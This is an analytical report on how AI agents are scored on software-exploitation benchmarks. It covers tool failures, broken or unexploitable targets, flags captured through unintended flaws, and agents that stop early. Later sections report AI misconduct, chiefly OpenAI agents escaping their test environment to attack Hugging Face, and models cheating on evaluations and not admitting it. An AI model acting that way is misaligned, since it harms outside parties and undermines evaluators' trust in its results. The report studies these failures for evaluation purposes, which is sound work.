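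These categories don't separate harness limits from tool misuse. The 26% includes agents that had no suitable tool as well as agents that had one but ran the wrong command. The categories also don't cover environment faults, so any broken targets in the sample would have been given another label.

Deng and colleagues tested their predictions by improving the tools. They gave one of the five systems, PentestGPT, the tool documentation and instructions it had lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. They later built a new agent around GPT-5.2 and added its parts one at a time:

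| Harness | XBOW challenges solved | Practice machines fully compromised (of 13) | GOAD machines compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With planning added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The better tools were documented interfaces for 38 security programs. Each interface checked a command before running it and returned the output in a consistent format. This helped on short tasks, but less than expected from the labels. If better tools had removed 68% of PentestGPT's failures on XBOW, its score would have risen from 27% to about 77%. The documentation removed about 15% of its failures (11 of 73 percentage points), and the interfaces removed about 30% of the new agent's failures (14 of 46).

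The comparison is rough, since the 68% covers five systems and documentation is only one kind of improvement. But there is still reason to expect a shortfall, because a failure with an obvious tool mistake may also have other causes. An agent that gets past a malformed command may meet another obstacle that it didn't reach in the earlier run.

Better tools made no difference on GOAD, which fits the prediction for long attacks. But the test had only five machines, so a small improvement would not have shown up.

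Type B failures depended on the harness too. The planning component estimates how difficult each line of attack is and drops the ones that look hopeless, while the memory component stores findings outside the conversation. Together they raised the XBOW score from 68% to 85% and doubled the number of GOAD machines compromised, with the same model. The distinction between Type A and Type B therefore doesn't separate failures caused by the harness from those caused by the model.

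Another experiment suggests that a harness can make an agent's mistakes more likely by keeping too much old text in the context window. Deng and colleagues gave three older models, including GPT-4o, 50 instructions preceded by varying amounts of output from earlier attacks. When this output filled 40% of the context window, the models followed 94% of the instructions. At 80%, they followed 61%. Of the failures beyond the 40% mark, 31% involved invented tool output and 27% involved plausible but incorrect commands. In a transcript, both kinds of failure would look like the agent's own misuse of tools.

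### Whether a tool mistake is a lack of ability

One side of the dispute holds that operating tools is part of exploitation ability. A person who understands a flaw but can't get a debugger to work has not built a working exploit. Interpreting crash reports is also a large part of the work, so an evaluator who excuses every misreading may remove some of the difficulty the benchmark is supposed to test. Koyalwar's audit gives this view some support. The failed agents usually knew what to do, and Koyalwar interprets the bottleneck as their difficulty acting on that knowledge.

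The other side wants to know what a determined user could get from the model. If a page of documentation turns a failure into a success, the failure is weak evidence about what that user could achieve, because the user can write the page. METR takes roughly this position in its guidance on elicitation, which means using better instructions, tools or additional training to bring out a model's best performance. METR gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do after some improvement. Someone may modify the model, for example after stealing it. Many users of a widely available model will try many approaches. A developer could have adjusted the model so that it fails the test but keeps the underlying ability.

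In guidance published on March 15, 2024, METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and a small fix would remove it on nearly any set of tasks. Examples are bugs, refusals and not knowing basic facts about how the tools work. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR also recognises that an easy fix for one task might cause problems on another.

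Tool mistakes can fall into any of METR's three groups. The failure is spurious when an agent keeps using the same few tools although better ones are available. Choosing the wrong tool for a particular situation is normally a tradeoff, because a rule that corrects the choice on one task may hurt performance on another. The failure is real when the agent misreads output because it lacks the technical knowledge.

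Under the guidance, an evaluator tries to reduce real failures on a separate set of practice tasks but does not correct those that still occur in the final test. The evaluator must fix every spurious failure by repeating the run, correcting the mistake and continuing from that point, or counting the run as a success. The last option seems too generous for exploitation tasks. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, most of the failures remained after the tools improved, so an agent that made a tool mistake would often have failed anyway. Repeating the run avoids having to guess whether the agent would have succeeded without the mistake.

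METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and says it had not confirmed by experiment that the groups behave as expected. The guidance seems to have no formal replacement. METR's better-known recent work measures time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In January 2026, METR expanded the set of tasks behind that measure from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026), but this doesn't settle how to classify a failed run.

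The two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. A company that wants to know what an agent will do unattended should count all tool misuse, since nobody will be there to correct it. Someone assessing a model's danger should first apply the obvious fixes and rerun the test, which can settle part of the dispute. A mistake is weak evidence of inability if a small, general change removes it, and stronger evidence if it persists after several reasonable changes.

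People can still disagree about which harness changes count as small. PentestGPT gained 11 points from documentation alone, while the new agent that reached 85% required about 8,500 lines of code. Most users would not write that much, but Deng and colleagues have published the code, so others can download it.

Better models also avoid some of these mistakes with the same harness. PentestGPT's XBOW score rose from 27% with GPT-4o to 42% with GPT-5, a larger gain than the documentation produced. The range of scores across the five systems also narrowed, from 27–39% to 40–49%. Harness differences may therefore matter less for strong models on short tasks, although the new agent's large gains with GPT-5.2 suggest they still matter. None of these experiments included attacks on compiled programs or operating-system kernels, which make up ExploitGym, so the share of its failures that better tools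 would prevent is unknown.

Koyalwar used two methods to separate failures caused by a lack of ability from failures to bring the ability out. The results differed by a factor of about five, which shows how uncertain any such estimate is. Koyalwar therefore treats every success rate in the audit as a minimum.

### Checks for environment faults

The argument about tool misuse applies only to runs in which the environment worked, which evaluators have to check separately. The most direct check is a scripted reference solution, a program that carries out a known successful attack and submits the flag. If the script fails, something is wrong with the target, the flag or the scoring. A successful run also proves that the target is exploitable.

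The script has to run under the same conditions as the agent, including the same network restrictions and time limit, and should preferably send its commands through the harness. Otherwise it could succeed on a target that the agent can't reach. The evaluator should rerun it whenever the benchmark is rebuilt. Bouchari and colleagues solved the 30 challenges by hand, which shows that the challenges worked at the time, but XBOW's later build failures show how quickly such evidence can go out of date.

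For ExploitGym tasks without a known working exploit, the proof-of-vulnerability input could serve as a weaker check of the environment. If the input no longer triggers the flaw, the task is probably broken. If it still does, the program is running and vulnerable, but the flag or the scoring could be faulty.

A health test before each run takes less work and catches faults that appear between runs. It can confirm that the target responds, the flag is in place, each tool returns the expected output for a simple command, and the model service answers in reasonable time. Repeating the test after the run would reveal a target that crashed partway through. Evaluators can also add a script that behaves only like an ordinary visitor and should never obtain the flag. Such a script might have exposed the Argus challenge that revealed its flag after a purchase.

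To find spurious failures, METR recommends looking in the results for tasks on which an agent's scores vary wildly between runs, and for low success rates on tasks that should be easy. METR also says that removing or repeating runs because of spurious failures should not lower the total score, and it treats a significantly lower score as evidence that someone has manipulated the evaluation. This rule suits tests for dangerous abilities, where a developer might want a low score. A vendor advertising its agent has the opposite incentive, so exclusions that raise the score need closer scrutiny in that case.

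Running the same task in two harnesses helps separate harness limits from other causes of failure. If a model fails in one harness and succeeds in another, the target must be exploitable and the model must be capable of the attack at least some of the time. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 11 of Bouchari and colleagues' 30 XBOW challenges in Claude Code, but only nine of all 104 in Deng and colleagues' new harness. Assuming both teams used the same versions of the challenges, the model must have solved at least two of those 11 in the new harness.

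Chance could explain a difference that small, because Opus 4.5 had one attempt at each challenge in Claude Code and three in the other harness. In Bouchari and colleagues' repeated runs, GPT-5 working as a single agent solved 19 challenges at least once in three attempts, but only 12 every time. With the full team, it also solved 19 at least once, and 16 every time. An evaluator who ran each challenge once could mistake this variation between attempts for a difference in how many challenges the model can solve in each harness.

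Failure under both harnesses is much less informative, because both may lack the same capability. Bouchari and colleagues interpret the shared ceiling of 19 as a sign of fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. A simpler explanation for three of the 11 unsolved challenges is that none of the four setups included a browser.

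## Targets that cannot be exploited

Bouchari and colleagues solved all 30 of their web challenges by hand, so when an agent failed one, they could rule out an impossible target. Most of ExploitGym's tasks come without a working exploit, so some of the failed runs there might have been against targets that no attacker could exploit.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls a task impossible if the target can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability, even if the agent could break in through another flaw. METR regards such tasks as effectively broken and says ExploitGym's developers included them unintentionally, since it isn't always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited.

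### Outcome, configuration and budget

Whether a target is exploitable depends on what the attacker has to achieve. ExploitGym sets a demanding standard, unauthorised code execution. Some flaws only let an attacker crash a program, while others let an attacker read private data without running code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion leaves out such partial results. A flaw that leaked every user's password would be severe, but it could still be an impossible task in ExploitGym if it didn't allow code execution.

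Whether a target can be exploited also depends on how it is built and configured. Google's OSS-Fuzz, the main source of the userspace tasks, tests programs with sanitizers, checks that halt a program at its first memory error. This also prevents exploitation, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt every userspace target without sanitizers.

Mitigations have a similar but weaker effect. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 targets with mitigations off, but only 45 of those with them on. GPT-5.5 fell from 120 to 21. The lost targets may have become impossible to exploit, or just harder. Some of the drop may also be chance, because an agent that exploited a target once could fail on a second try under the same conditions.

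One kernel setting, which controls whether ordinary users can reach certain parts of the kernel, is easier to interpret. If a flaw is in one of those parts, blocking that access probably prevents any attacker, however skilled, from exploiting it.

Budget is a harder condition to set. If a skilled team needs three months to exploit a flaw, the target is exploitable, but an agent with two hours has almost no chance. If evaluators called that target unexploitable, the category would be useless, because it would include nearly every target that an agent failed to exploit in time. Evaluators should judge exploitability by a much larger budget than the agent's, such as months of expert work, and state that budget. The agent's lack of time then counts as part of the difficulty.

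### A program that provably cannot be exploited

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) gives a formal treatment of exploitability. Dullien starts from the machine the programmer meant to build, described as a set of states and the permitted steps between them. The actual program imitates this machine on a real computer. A bug can push the computer into a state that has no counterpart in the design, which Dullien calls a weird state.

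The designer specifies security properties, which are statements about the program that should always be true. The attacker's goal is to violate one of them, so a weird state matters for security only if it can lead to a violation.

Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. Anyone who sends the right password gets the matching secret. Passwords and secrets are 32-bit numbers, so there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. The security property is that an attacker can't do better than guessing:

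P(attacker obtains the secret) ≤ (n_setup + n_exploit) / 2³²

Here n_setup is the number of steps the attacker takes before a defender stores a randomly chosen secret, and n_exploit is the number taken afterwards. With a million steps in total, the attacker's chance of success should be at most about one in 4,300. An attack with a higher chance violates the property, but one that only crashes the server doesn't.

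Dullien wrote this server in two versions for a simple imaginary computer. One version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from start to end. For speed, the other uses linked lists, in which each entry records the location of the next. Dullien then imagined an attacker who can flip any single bit of the computer's memory. This attacker can exploit the linked-list version, but Dullien proves that the array version is safe from this attacker.

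Both versions have the same specification and face the same attacker, so the difference comes entirely from how the programmer stored the data. Even an accurate description of a flaw may therefore not be enough to tell whether a target is exploitable.

### Why failures never settle the question

A single working input shows that a target is exploitable, but showing that it isn't requires ruling out every input and every sequence of inputs. Dullien could do this for the array version because the program is tiny and the imaginary computer has only 65,536 memory cells. A comparable proof for a whole browser engine or operating-system kernel is probably infeasible, although a simple argument may be enough to show that some individual flaws can't be exploited.

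Dullien also writes that non-exploitability is "the exception, not the rule" when an attacker has enough time to prepare an exploit, and that a program's complexity helps the attacker. This seems to conflict with ExploitGym, which estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. The two claims could both be true, because Dullien's attacker can choose which bit to corrupt, while a real flaw may give an attacker much less choice. Dullien also counts the violation of any security property, while ExploitGym counts only code execution. Still, Dullien's claim is a good reason to doubt an "impossible" label that rests only on failed attempts.

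A failed attempt is evidence that a target cannot be exploited, but repeated failures add less evidence when the attempts have more in common. Suppose that 65% of a benchmark's targets are exploitable and that an agent succeeds on half of those. After one failure, the chance that the target is exploitable falls from 65% to 48% (0.325 divided by 0.325 + 0.35). If further attempts were independent, five failures would reduce it to about 5%.

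Now suppose the agent always succeeds on half of the exploitable targets and never on the other half. Its average success rate is the same, but after the first failure the next four failures add no information, and the chance stays at 48%. Real agents presumably fall between these two cases.

For this reason, failures by several different models are better evidence that a target cannot be exploited than repeated failures by one. In ExploitGym's two-hour runs, Claude Mythos Preview had a higher score than GPT-5.5, but it failed on 26 targets that only GPT-5.5 exploited.

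### Kernel bugs that looked minor

Fuzzers are a poor guide to exploitability because they are built to find bugs and normally stop at the first sign of one. Google's syzbot, which has fuzzed the Linux kernel continuously since 2017, names each report after that first sign. If a bug first appears as an improper read of memory but would later let an attacker overwrite memory, syzbot reports only the read.

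In *SyzScope*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how often such reports understate a bug. They collected 1,170 syzbot bugs with low-risk symptoms, such as warnings, crashes and improper reads. They then looked for high-risk effects, which let an attacker write to memory improperly, redirect the kernel's execution or free memory that should not be freed. Their system lets the kernel continue past the first error and searches for other effects of the same bug. It ran for at most eight hours per bug on one processor core.

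The search found high-risk effects in 183 bugs, or about 16%. The share varied greatly with the first symptom:

| First symptom | Bugs examined | Bugs with high-risk effects |
|---|---|---|
| Improper read of memory | 287 | 137 (48%) |
| Warning, crash or other error | 883 | 46 (5%) |

These shares are probably too low. Among bugs that the maintainers had fixed, 18% had high-risk effects, compared with 11% of bugs that were still open. For the open bugs, the researchers had skipped one stage of the search, because without a patch they couldn't confirm that a new effect came from the same bug. In a separate sample of 53 bugs, the system found high-risk effects in two only when an extra analysis guided the search. Without it, four hours of searching found no such effects in either bug, so both would have looked minor.

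However, a bug with a high-risk effect may not be exploitable. Zou and colleagues say they do not claim that all of these bugs are, because an attacker would still have to complete several difficult steps and overcome the kernel's defences. They examined a few of the most promising cases further and wrote working attacks for three.

A wrong rating can have serious consequences. Zou and colleagues describe a kernel bug that syzbot reported and the maintainers fixed within 52 days. The fix took more than a year to reach Android phones because nobody had recognised how serious the bug was, and Google found out only once attackers were using it.

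The 16% figure can't be carried over to ExploitGym, which took only high-severity memory errors and data races (bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations) from syzbot. The study behind the figure does show that a mild crash report is weak evidence that a task is impossible. GPT-5.4's browser exploit, for example, began with an input that produced only a harmless error message on the ordinary build.

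### Where a benchmark gets its tasks

The share of impossible tasks depends mostly on where the benchmark's authors find their vulnerabilities. ExploitGym has six main sources:

| Part of ExploitGym | Source | What the source provides | Comes with a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace | OSS-Fuzz, by way of CyberGym | Fuzzer-found flaw, triggering input and patch | No |
| Userspace | OSV, a public vulnerability database | Flaw found by other means, such as a code audit, and patch | No |
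| V8 | ClusterFuzz, Google's fuzzing system | Fuzzer-found flaw and a test that came with the patch | No |
| V8 | Reports filed by people | Flaw and an attached triggering input | Not required |
| Linux kernel | kernelCTF, a Google programme | Full exploit and written explanation | Yes |
| Linux kernel | syzbot | Fuzzer-found flaw and a program that triggers it | No |

A benchmark built only from kernelCTF entries should contain almost no impossible tasks, but one built only from fuzzer crashes might contain a great many.

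All of the tasks with supplied exploits are among the 193 kernel tasks, some of which come from syzbot. Wang and colleagues screened the others. For V8, they kept 185 of 403 candidates after confirming, among other things, that the input triggered the flaw. But this kind of screening removes broken tasks without removing impossible ones, since an input can trigger a flaw that cannot be exploited.

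Even for a kernelCTF task, the supplied exploit proves only that someone exploited the flaw in the original setting. ExploitGym places its flag behind its own sandbox (a restricted environment), and Wang and colleagues note that small changes in a kernel's version or settings can drastically alter its behavior. An evaluator would run the original exploit against the finished task to confirm that the task can be exploited.

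A target known to be exploitable can still be very hard to exploit. Only the kernel part of ExploitGym comes with exploits, yet Claude Mythos Preview had its lowest success rate there. Unexploitable targets may explain some of the failures on syzbot tasks, but not those on kernelCTF tasks, as long as the supplied exploits still work in ExploitGym's environment.

### Tasks that an expert has already solved

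Some evaluators avoid the problem by having a person solve each task first. For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz Research, the research team of a cloud-security company, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models, built ten web challenges based on real security failures. An experienced penetration tester solved all ten before the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025.

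All three models solved the same nine challenges. The tenth required searching a company's public code repositories for passwords left there by mistake, and no model solved it in any run. Because the tester had solved it, the evaluators could look for the cause in the agents' behavior. They concluded that the agents had kept attacking the website directly and never considered looking elsewhere. If nobody had solved the challenge first, the evaluators would also have had to consider whether it was impossible.

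An agent may fail a task that a tester has already solved because the agent's environment blocks a website or tool that the tester could use. It can also fail by chance. On three of the nine solved challenges, the agents found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs.

Wang and colleagues explain that ExploitGym lacks a complete set of exploits because exploitation is difficult. An expert can solve ten web challenges far more easily than 898 tasks in large, complex programs. They also see an advantage in not having a complete set, because complete solutions are not widely available for models to memorise during training. However, the kernelCTF exploits are public and come with detailed explanations, so a model that succeeds on one of those tasks may be relying partly on memory.

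A benchmark that includes only tasks experts have solved leaves out targets that are exploitable but too hard for those experts. A very strong agent would stand out on those tasks. An unsolved task could therefore be worth keeping, as long as the evaluator reports it separately from the tasks with known solutions.

Having experts attempt a random sample of the unsolved tasks is cheaper. If they exploited 20 of 50, at least about 40% of all unsolved tasks would be exploitable, within sampling error. It would remain uncertain whether the other 30 could be exploited.

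### How many ExploitGym tasks are solvable

Three figures bear on ExploitGym's solvable share, and they are far apart:

| Basis of the figure | Tasks | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in the published runs | 239 | 27% |
| The benchmark authors' estimate of solvable tasks | about 540 to 630 | 60–70% |
| Tasks solved at least once in OpenAI's internal evaluations | 700 | 78% |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a security incident, which states that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks. The middle figure is second-hand, and *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports it without explaining how it was derived. It applies to runs with mitigations off, and *Brief notes* says that switching them on would probably make substantially more tasks impossible.

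Much of the gap between 239 and 700 is probably due to effort. Most of the published runs gave each model one two-hour attempt per task. OpenAI made many attempts, used a more capable unreleased model, and in some runs allowed far more reasoning than its products do. Extra attempts can raise the number of tasks solved at least once but can't lower it.

The two counts also define a solved task differently. In the published runs, a task counted as solved only if the agent used the intended vulnerability. METR understands that in OpenAI's runs, any correct flag was enough. The 700 may therefore include tasks where agents got the flag only through another flaw or by cheating.

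This could also explain why OpenAI's count is higher than the authors' estimate of solvable tasks. The two figures would agree if between 77% and 90% of the 700 tasks are solvable through the intended flaw. That is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and the estimate may just be too low. OpenAI's settings are also unknown. *Brief notes* points out that the company may have run the benchmark with mitigations on, which would make 700 even more surprising.

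The safest minimum is 239, barring mistakes by the judges. Neither of the other figures is a firm maximum, because some of the 198 unsolved tasks may just be very hard. GPT-6 Astra's announced score of 42.4% is about 381 tasks, which would raise the minimum considerably if OpenAI checked for the intended vulnerability in that test.

Labeling tasks impossible after a round of failures is also risky. The published runs left 659 tasks unsolved. If OpenAI's count is right, its models later found a correct answer for at least 461 of them, though not necessarily by the intended route.

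### Flags captured through another flaw

A benchmark that checks only the flag can also make an impossible target look exploitable, because the agent may have broken in through a different flaw. The gap between flags and successes that ExploitGym's judges found for GPT-5.5 appears in every other model's results too:

| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
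| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Of the 575 captured flags, 206 (36%) came by another route. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. Claude Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 31% more successes.

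In the transcripts, Wang and colleagues found two ways this happened. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for another. If the agent was right, the target was impossible under the benchmark's rules, but scoring by the flag alone would still have counted it as solved.

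In these runs, the agents found and exploited a flaw that nobody had pointed out to them, which Wang and colleagues consider an important sign of capability in itself. The runs are false successes only in the sense that they don't show whether the agents could exploit the intended vulnerability.

It isn't always clear whether an exploit counts as using the intended vulnerability, since it can combine several flaws. According to *Brief notes*, the prompt required the intended vulnerability to contribute something meaningful to the attack, such as the ability to read or write memory, and not merely be triggered along the way. ExploitGym's two AI judges disagreed on 19 (6%) of the 313 captured flags they both reviewed.

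Wiz Research and Irregular saw a cruder kind of false success. An agent that had run out of ideas for attacking a website found the flag in a part of the test setup that a configuration mistake had left open. It submitted the flag without solving the challenge, and the evaluators then fixed the mistake.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Impossible tasks give agents a stronger incentive to cheat, because no honest method will work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attempting ExploitGym left their test environment without authorisation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI names impossible tasks as one of three contributing factors, along with messages from other agents and the models' persistence during long runs.

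The agents exchanged those messages on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, which make up only 22% of the benchmark. An unsolved task was therefore more than forty times as likely to come up as a solved one.

The effect of impossibility is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty. An agent that solves an easy task can stop, while one facing a very hard task keeps working and has more time to find the board. OpenAI found that participation could rise with both task difficulty and the amount of reasoning. The agents' beliefs may still have mattered. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models concluded some tasks might be impossible, and this appears to have motivated them to cheat.

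*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security task in AISI's own tests that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. One model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert, although it did no damage. As with an unexploitable flaw, the agent had a goal that it couldn't reach by legitimate means.

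AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Every model AISI tested for this behavior tried to cheat at least some of the time, including on tasks that were possible. AISI measured this with an automated monitor that reads transcripts, and treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may miss cases.

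When AISI asked the models about their behavior, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes a capability score. As far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results.

Evaluators can also make tasks impossible on purpose to measure cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) consists of programming tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass. Any success must involve cheating, so evaluators don't need to judge the agent's intentions or interpret its transcript. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. According to a summary by NIST, the US standards institute, some leading models cheated in most cases.

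AISI, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The results may differ because AISI counted every attempt, while a model passes an ImpossibleBench task only if its cheating works. Stronger models are probably better at cheating successfully. The tasks also differed, since AISI used security tests and most of its tasks were presumably solvable.

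An exploitation benchmark could adapt the idea by including some targets with the vulnerability already patched. ExploitGym has a patch for each flaw, so building these versions should be fairly easy. An agent that captured the flag from a patched target must have cheated or used another flaw, unless the patch was incomplete. The rate of such captures would give a rough estimate of the rate of false successes on the ordinary tasks. But because impossible tasks seem to encourage cheating, the estimate might be too high, and the evaluator would need an especially secure test environment.

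## Agents that stop early and call the target unexploitable

An agent that faces an impossible target can stop and honestly report that the target isn't exploitable instead of cheating. If the report is correct, this is the best possible result, but ExploitGym still counts it as a failure. An agent can also wrongly report that a target isn't exploitable when another agent goes on to exploit it.

An agent may stop early and call the target unexploitable for at least four reasons, which fall under three of the four conditions for a success. The verdict may be correct (E). The agent may have misjudged an exploitable target or lacked the persistence for a long task (both B). It may also have been reluctant to write an exploit but not openly refused (A), in which case a refusal detector would find nothing.

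### Claude Opus 4.7 and its predecessor

In ExploitGym's main runs, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 averaged 14.4 minutes and 54 model calls per task, compared with 66.7 minutes and 286 calls for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues inspected the transcripts and found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently ended runs early after judging the target unexploitable. They don't report how many runs ended this way.

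They publish average run lengths for successes and for all tasks, from which we can calculate the averages for failures. The failures below include runs that captured a flag through an unintended flaw.

| Model | Minutes per success | Minutes per failure | Calls per success | Calls per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 55 | 112 | 226 | 303 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 73 | 257 | 394 |
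| GPT-5.4 | 51 | 107 | 220 | 458 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 68 | 102 | 289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 76 | 170 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 | 14 | 102 | 54 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63 | 118 | 149 | 246 |

Opus 4.7 is the only model whose failed runs were shorter than its successful ones. The two Opus models needed the same number of calls to succeed, but Opus 4.7's failed runs ended after about half that number on average, while Opus 4.6's ended after nearly three times that number.

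Opus 4.7 would probably have gained only a handful of successes by working longer on the runs it abandoned. Opus 4.6 did keep working, but nearly all of its successes in the six-hour experiment came within the first half hour. This estimate assumes that the two models have similar ability.

With one attempt per task, the gap of eight successes could also be partly chance. The gap in captured flags is harder to attribute to chance, since Opus 4.6 captured 36 and Opus 4.7 captured 9. Opus 4.6 captured 21 of its flags through a flaw other than the intended one, compared with two for Opus 4.7. Early stopping would help explain this difference, because an agent that quits after dismissing the intended flaw won't come across another.

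Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed runs lasted 76 minutes on average, longer than Opus 4.6's. A mixture of short runs and runs that hit the two-hour limit could produce that figure, so an evaluator who saw only it would miss the early stopping seen in the transcripts.

### Why the newer model stopped sooner

The two Opus models ran under different conditions. Cheng and colleagues confirm that Anthropic ran the Opus 4.6 trials, but they don't list Opus 4.7 among the trials it ran. Both models used the same version of Claude Code, but Opus 4.6 ran at the highest effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, and Opus 4.7 ran one level lower. Wang and colleagues say they made this exception because they often observed early termination, which suggests that Opus 4.7 also stopped early at the highest level. They don't say whether the lower setting helped.

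Opus 4.7's working style can't explain its low call count, because a model that works in smaller steps should need more calls to do the same work. The security company XBOW tested Opus 4.7 before its release, and *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that it took smaller steps than Opus 4.6, which tended to write long scripts that tried several things at once. Opus 4.7 found fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 for a given number of model calls but more for a given amount of text. Its average of 54 calls therefore suggests that it had done even less of the work when it stopped than the same count would for Opus 4.6.

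Training is a more plausible explanation. In its announcement of Opus 4.7, Anthropic says it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The announcement does not describe the method or how well it worked. Such training could have removed knowledge that exploits depend on, or made the model quicker to stop working on exploitation tasks. Either effect might lead the model to report that a target is "not exploitable".

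Cheng and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models on 12 recent attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money. Only Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview could exploit one of the harder contracts, which is some evidence against a broad loss of skill in Opus 4.7. But smart contracts have little in common with the memory errors that make up most of ExploitGym, so a narrower loss is still possible.

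Opus 4.7 may also simply be more inclined than Opus 4.6 to answer no. HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws for other firms, gave both models vulnerable and patched copies of open-source programs and asked whether each copy was vulnerable. Mazlumoglu, Van Der Velde and Wijpkema, in *We Benchmarked Opus 4.7 on Vulnerability Validation. Here's What We Found*, report that Opus 4.7 raised about 3.5 times fewer false alarms. Opus 4.6 caught nearly every real flaw, and they suggest keeping Opus 4.6 where missing a flaw is unacceptable, which implies that Opus 4.7 missed more. The same tendency in ExploitGym would save time on impossible targets but lose some exploitable ones. However, HackerOne sells this kind of checking and did not publish the underlying counts. Recognising a flaw is also easier than deciding whether it allows code execution.

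### Asking the agent to continue

An evaluator can test for low persistence by telling an agent that has stopped to keep going. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) did this on 41 V8 flaws with the standard defences switched on. Its agents get the patch and up to 300 turns (each turn is one round of reasoning plus one tool call). The scoring records 16 steps on the way to full control of the program, so a run that falls short can still earn partial credit.

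Some models stopped long before turn 300, although the instructions told them not to give up. Lee and Brumley therefore added a second version in which the harness prompts a model to continue if it stops calling tools. The harness also prompts it to submit partial work and to wrap up near the end. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model used to gain at least limited control inside the browser engine, in the best of three runs.

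| Model | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |

Opus 4.7's average cost per run rose from about $30 to $46, so it evidently did more work, but it reached this stage on no more flaws than before. Stopping early doesn't seem to have been its main problem on these targets. The result is less informative about ExploitGym's userspace tasks, which are easier and ran without defences.

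GPT-5.5 improved a lot, so some of its earlier failures came from stopping, or at least from not submitting partial work. Gemini's decline is hard to interpret and is partly an environment fault, because model service failures, which cut runs short, became about three times as common.

Lee and Brumley argue that reasoning, not the budget, limits the public models, because the models' runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. This argument is weaker than it seems, because agents that quit too soon would produce the same pattern, and GPT-5.5's gains suggest that some did.

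Unstated reluctance needs a different test, such as comparing the fully trained model with a "helpful-only" version, which has had less training to avoid harm. Anthropic used a helpful-only version to measure the ability to run online influence campaigns for its Claude Opus 5 system card. The fully trained model refused those tasks. If the helpful-only version stopped less often on exploitation tasks and solved more of them, reluctance would be a plausible cause of the early stops. However, the two versions may also differ in general ability, which is the weakness David and Gervais found in their model pairs.

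### A harmless error that led to an exploit

Wang and colleagues describe a V8 exploit that GPT-5.4 built from a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 first confirmed that the supplied input did no damage on the release build. An agent that stopped there could have plausibly but wrongly called the target unexploitable. GPT-5.4 instead investigated why the error occurred and found that the flaw had a more serious effect under other conditions. The model is unlikely to have remembered a published solution, because the flaw was reported in October 2025, after its training data ends.

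The exploit worked only with the defences off, as they were in the main runs. A verdict of "not exploitable" would have been wrong in those runs, but it may be right for the same flaw with the defences on. An agent's verdict is therefore hard to grade unless the agent states which configuration it applies to.

Human experts make similar mistakes. According to Lee and Brumley, Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed one approach to exploiting a V8 flaw and rejected it as too complex, but Claude Mythos Preview later made it work. An expert's opinion that a target is unexploitable is therefore weak ground truth for grading an agent, at least without an argument that others can check.

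### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

Suppose every agent had to end its run with an explicit verdict. Comparing the verdicts with the truth gives four groups of targets, whose sizes are a, b, c and d:

| Agent's verdict | Target is exploitable | Target is not exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | Correct (a) | False alarm (b) |
| Not exploitable | False dismissal (c) | Correct dismissal (d) |

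The false-dismissal rate is c / (a + c), the share of exploitable targets that the agent dismisses. The false-alarm rate is b / (b + d), the share of unexploitable targets that it calls exploitable. An evaluator needs both, because an agent that dismisses every target has a false-alarm rate of zero.

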